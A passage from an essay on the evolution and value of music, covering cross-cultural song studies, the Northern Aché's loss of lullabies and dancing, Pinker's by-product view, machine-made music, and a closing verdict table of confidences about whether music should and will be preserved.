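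Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and diversity in human song*, searched anthropologists' reports on 315 societies and found music in 309. Other documents described music in the remaining six. The researchers then compared 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies with other passages by the same writers. The descriptions of singing dealt with dancing 1,499 times, against about 431 expected by chance, and with infant care 63 times, against 44 expected, a real but much weaker link. Songs varied about six times as much within societies as between them, so most societies had solemn, lively and quiet songs.

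Mehr and colleagues also collected 118 recordings from 86 societies and asked 29,357 visitors to a website to guess which of four purposes each song served. Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Listeners correctly identified 54 per cent of dance songs, 46 per cent of lullabies, 43 per cent of healing songs and 26 per cent of love songs. If music had evolved mainly for courtship, one might expect love songs to be the easiest to recognise.

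Musical tastes differ more than these results suggest. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* notes that the preference for consonant over dissonant sounds varies across cultures. Preserving European harmony would therefore preserve one musical tradition rather than something all humans share.

The survey also could not show that every society has lullabies, because the researchers looked for one lullaby from each of 30 regions, and a region contains many societies. Drawing on 43 years of research, Manvir Singh, who had worked on that survey, and the anthropologist Kim Hill reported in 2025 that the Northern Aché, about 800 people in eastern Paraguay, do not dance, and do not sing to their babies. Northern Aché adults do sing, usually alone. Parents calm their babies with playful talk and funny faces. A photograph in Newser's *Universal Human Behaviors Vanish With Cultural Trauma*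 (2025) shows a mother licking her child to soothe it.

The Northern Aché seem to have lost these customs. Tarita (2025), in *This Indigenous Group Doesn't Sing to Babies or Dance*, reports that their close relatives, the Southern Aché, still dance and make music in groups. The Northern Aché also lost the ability to make fire and keep embers burning instead. They may have lost dancing and lullabies at the same time, when their numbers were very small. Another possibility, described in Nautilus, is that the losses came in the twentieth century, when epidemics and colonists killed many Northern Aché and the survivors had to move to a reservation.

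The two peoples separated only about two centuries ago, or some eight generations, far too recently for selection to dismantle a complex mechanism. Northern Aché babies have therefore almost certainly inherited whatever musical capacities Southern Aché babies have. According to ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025), Singh does not think the study refutes the idea that humans evolved adaptations for dancing or responding to lullabies. But he concludes that people depend on teaching to keep these customs much more than he had thought. The Northern Aché had crying babies to calm but did not reinvent lullabies.

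The Northern Aché case also limits what music can explain about cooperation. Northern Aché hunters are known among anthropologists for sharing meat with their whole band. Group music may strengthen bonds, but people can evidently form strong bonds without it.

### Would music be worth less as cheesecake?

Pinker expected his view of music to reassure people that he did not see natural selection everywhere. Instead, it angered some musicians and scholars, who thought music would somehow be validated if selection had produced it (*Steve Pinker on the evolutionary significance of music*, Why Evolution Is True, 2014).

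If geneticists proved Pinker right, a widow who plays the song from her wedding would still have the same reason to play it, and a choir would enjoy its rehearsals just as much. If they proved instead that music evolved to intimidate neighbouring groups, the choir would not start to value its singing as a threat. People value music for how it sounds and what it does in their lives, and neither discovery would change that.

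The reason to be wary of cheesecake is that too much of it makes people ill. If it were good for the heart, the fact that our liking for it is a by-product would be no reason to avoid it. A critic might object that people do want some things less when they learn that their liking for them is a side effect. For example, someone who finds out how a snack company exploits the taste for fat may stop buying its snacks. But the reason to be wary of those snacks is also that too much of them is harmful. So the question is whether music harms people in the conditions they now live in.

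Among hunter-gatherers, hearing a song meant that a singer was nearby. Recordings broke that link more than a century ago, so a person listening to one alone is responding to a sign of company when no one is there. That satisfies the first two steps for diagnosing mismatch. The third requires evidence that people are worse off, and there is little. Savage and colleagues mention people who listen alone to lift their mood or stay awake while driving. Loud music can damage hearing, and armies have marched to music in terrible causes, but people can address those harms by turning down the volume and rejecting the causes.

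The same test could shorten the procedure. Anyone deciding what to preserve can first ask whether a trait is worth having, and investigate its evolved function only to learn what sustains it or what changing it might break.

### Could people do without it?

Pinker wrote that music could vanish from our species and the rest of our way of life would be virtually unchanged. A few people in every hundred hear normally and enjoy other pleasures but get none from music, which makes them a partial test of this claim. Savage and colleagues predict that they will have weaker social bonds than other people. If researchers found their friendships to be just as strong, that would count against the bonding theory and suggest that engineers could remove the pleasure of music without much damage to anything else, though removing it would still be a loss. These people also live among friends who sing and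 dance, so studying them can't show what would happen if nobody did.

Whether music would last without protection depends partly on why people have it. The table shows what each theory implies, including for music made by machines.

| If music evolved for | What would weaken it | How machine-made music matters |
|---|---|---|
| Courtship | Minds that copy themselves and need no mates | Composing impresses nobody if a machine could have done it, but live playing still can |
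| Signals between groups | A better way to judge allies | Groups that have never practised can sound as if they have |
| Signals to babies | Other ways of showing attention | A machine can adjust its song to a baby while the parent is elsewhere |
| Bonding | People no longer making music together | Dancing to it with friends should still work, but listening alone should not |
| Nothing (a by-product) | A stronger or cheaper pleasure | Machines may produce stronger cheesecake |

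A signal becomes less reliable when it is easy to fake. Suppose half of all groups are well practised, and nine in ten of these sound tightly coordinated, compared with one in ten of the others. A stranger who hears a tightly coordinated group can be 90 per cent sure that it has practised. If software lets six in ten unpractised groups sound tightly coordinated, the figure falls to 60 per cent. Bostrom's doubt that display would keep art alive therefore applies to music even before anyone can inspect minds directly.

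Listeners already have trouble telling machine-made music from human music. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, published by the streaming service Deezer in November 2025, 97 per cent failed a listening test that mixed machine-made tracks with a human one. About half said that being unable to tell made them uncomfortable, which suggests that many people care who made the music as well as how it sounds.

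Bonding depends less on who composed the music. *The origins and function of musical performance*, a review of experiments on singing and dancing, reports that people feel closer to those they make music with, but not to close friends who are absent. A wedding party could therefore dance to a song composed by a machine and feel just as close. A man who listens to the same song alone on a train should feel no closer to anyone, whoever wrote it. The danger for bonding is that people will stop making music or dancing together because listening alone is so easy.

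In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa told the US Congress that recorded music would stop people singing, until evolution removed their vocal cords as it had removed the tail. In 2019 the association Chorus America estimated that 54 million Americans, or about one in six, sang in choirs. A choir association may overcount singers, but Sousa was clearly wrong about the vocal cords. He had more reason to worry about musical customs, since the Northern Aché lost some of theirs. Other societies have some protection that the Northern Aché lacked, because recordings and written music would let people relearn much of what they had stopped teaching.

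### A verdict on music

A human-centred future should keep music, and people should take more care to preserve music-making than listening. Machines can supply endless songs but not the experience of singing in a choir or to one's own child. Preserving that experience mainly requires adults to keep singing with children and teaching them, which takes few resources and is easy to reverse. Nobody needs to impose dancing on the Northern Aché. But if people who had never known a custom were content without it, that would prove little, as with the edit that removed psychopathy.

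The confidences below are rough judgements. The survival step has three rows because listening, making music together and music among other minds face different risks.

| Step | Judgement about music | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Selection favoured some musical abilities for the sake of music itself | 60% |
| Shared | Nearly everyone inherits the capacity to respond to music | 95% |
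| Worth | Music is worth keeping whatever it evolved for | 95% |
| Fit with surroundings | Modern listening does most people no serious harm | 85% |
| Alteration | Removing the pleasure of music would be a loss, even if nothing else changed | 95% |
| Survival | People will still enjoy music in a century if nobody acts | 95% |
| Survival | Most societies will still make music together in a century if nobody acts | 80% |
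| Survival | Music would last among minds that copy themselves freely and compete for resources | 20% |

The verdict depends mainly on the judgement that music is worth having. It would be the same if the first figure fell from 60 per cent to zero, but nobody would have a reason to protect music if it were worth nothing. Someone who argued instead that the future should keep music because it evolved to bond groups would need that theory to be true, which has perhaps a 30 per cent chance, and would still have to answer the example of lethal jealousy.
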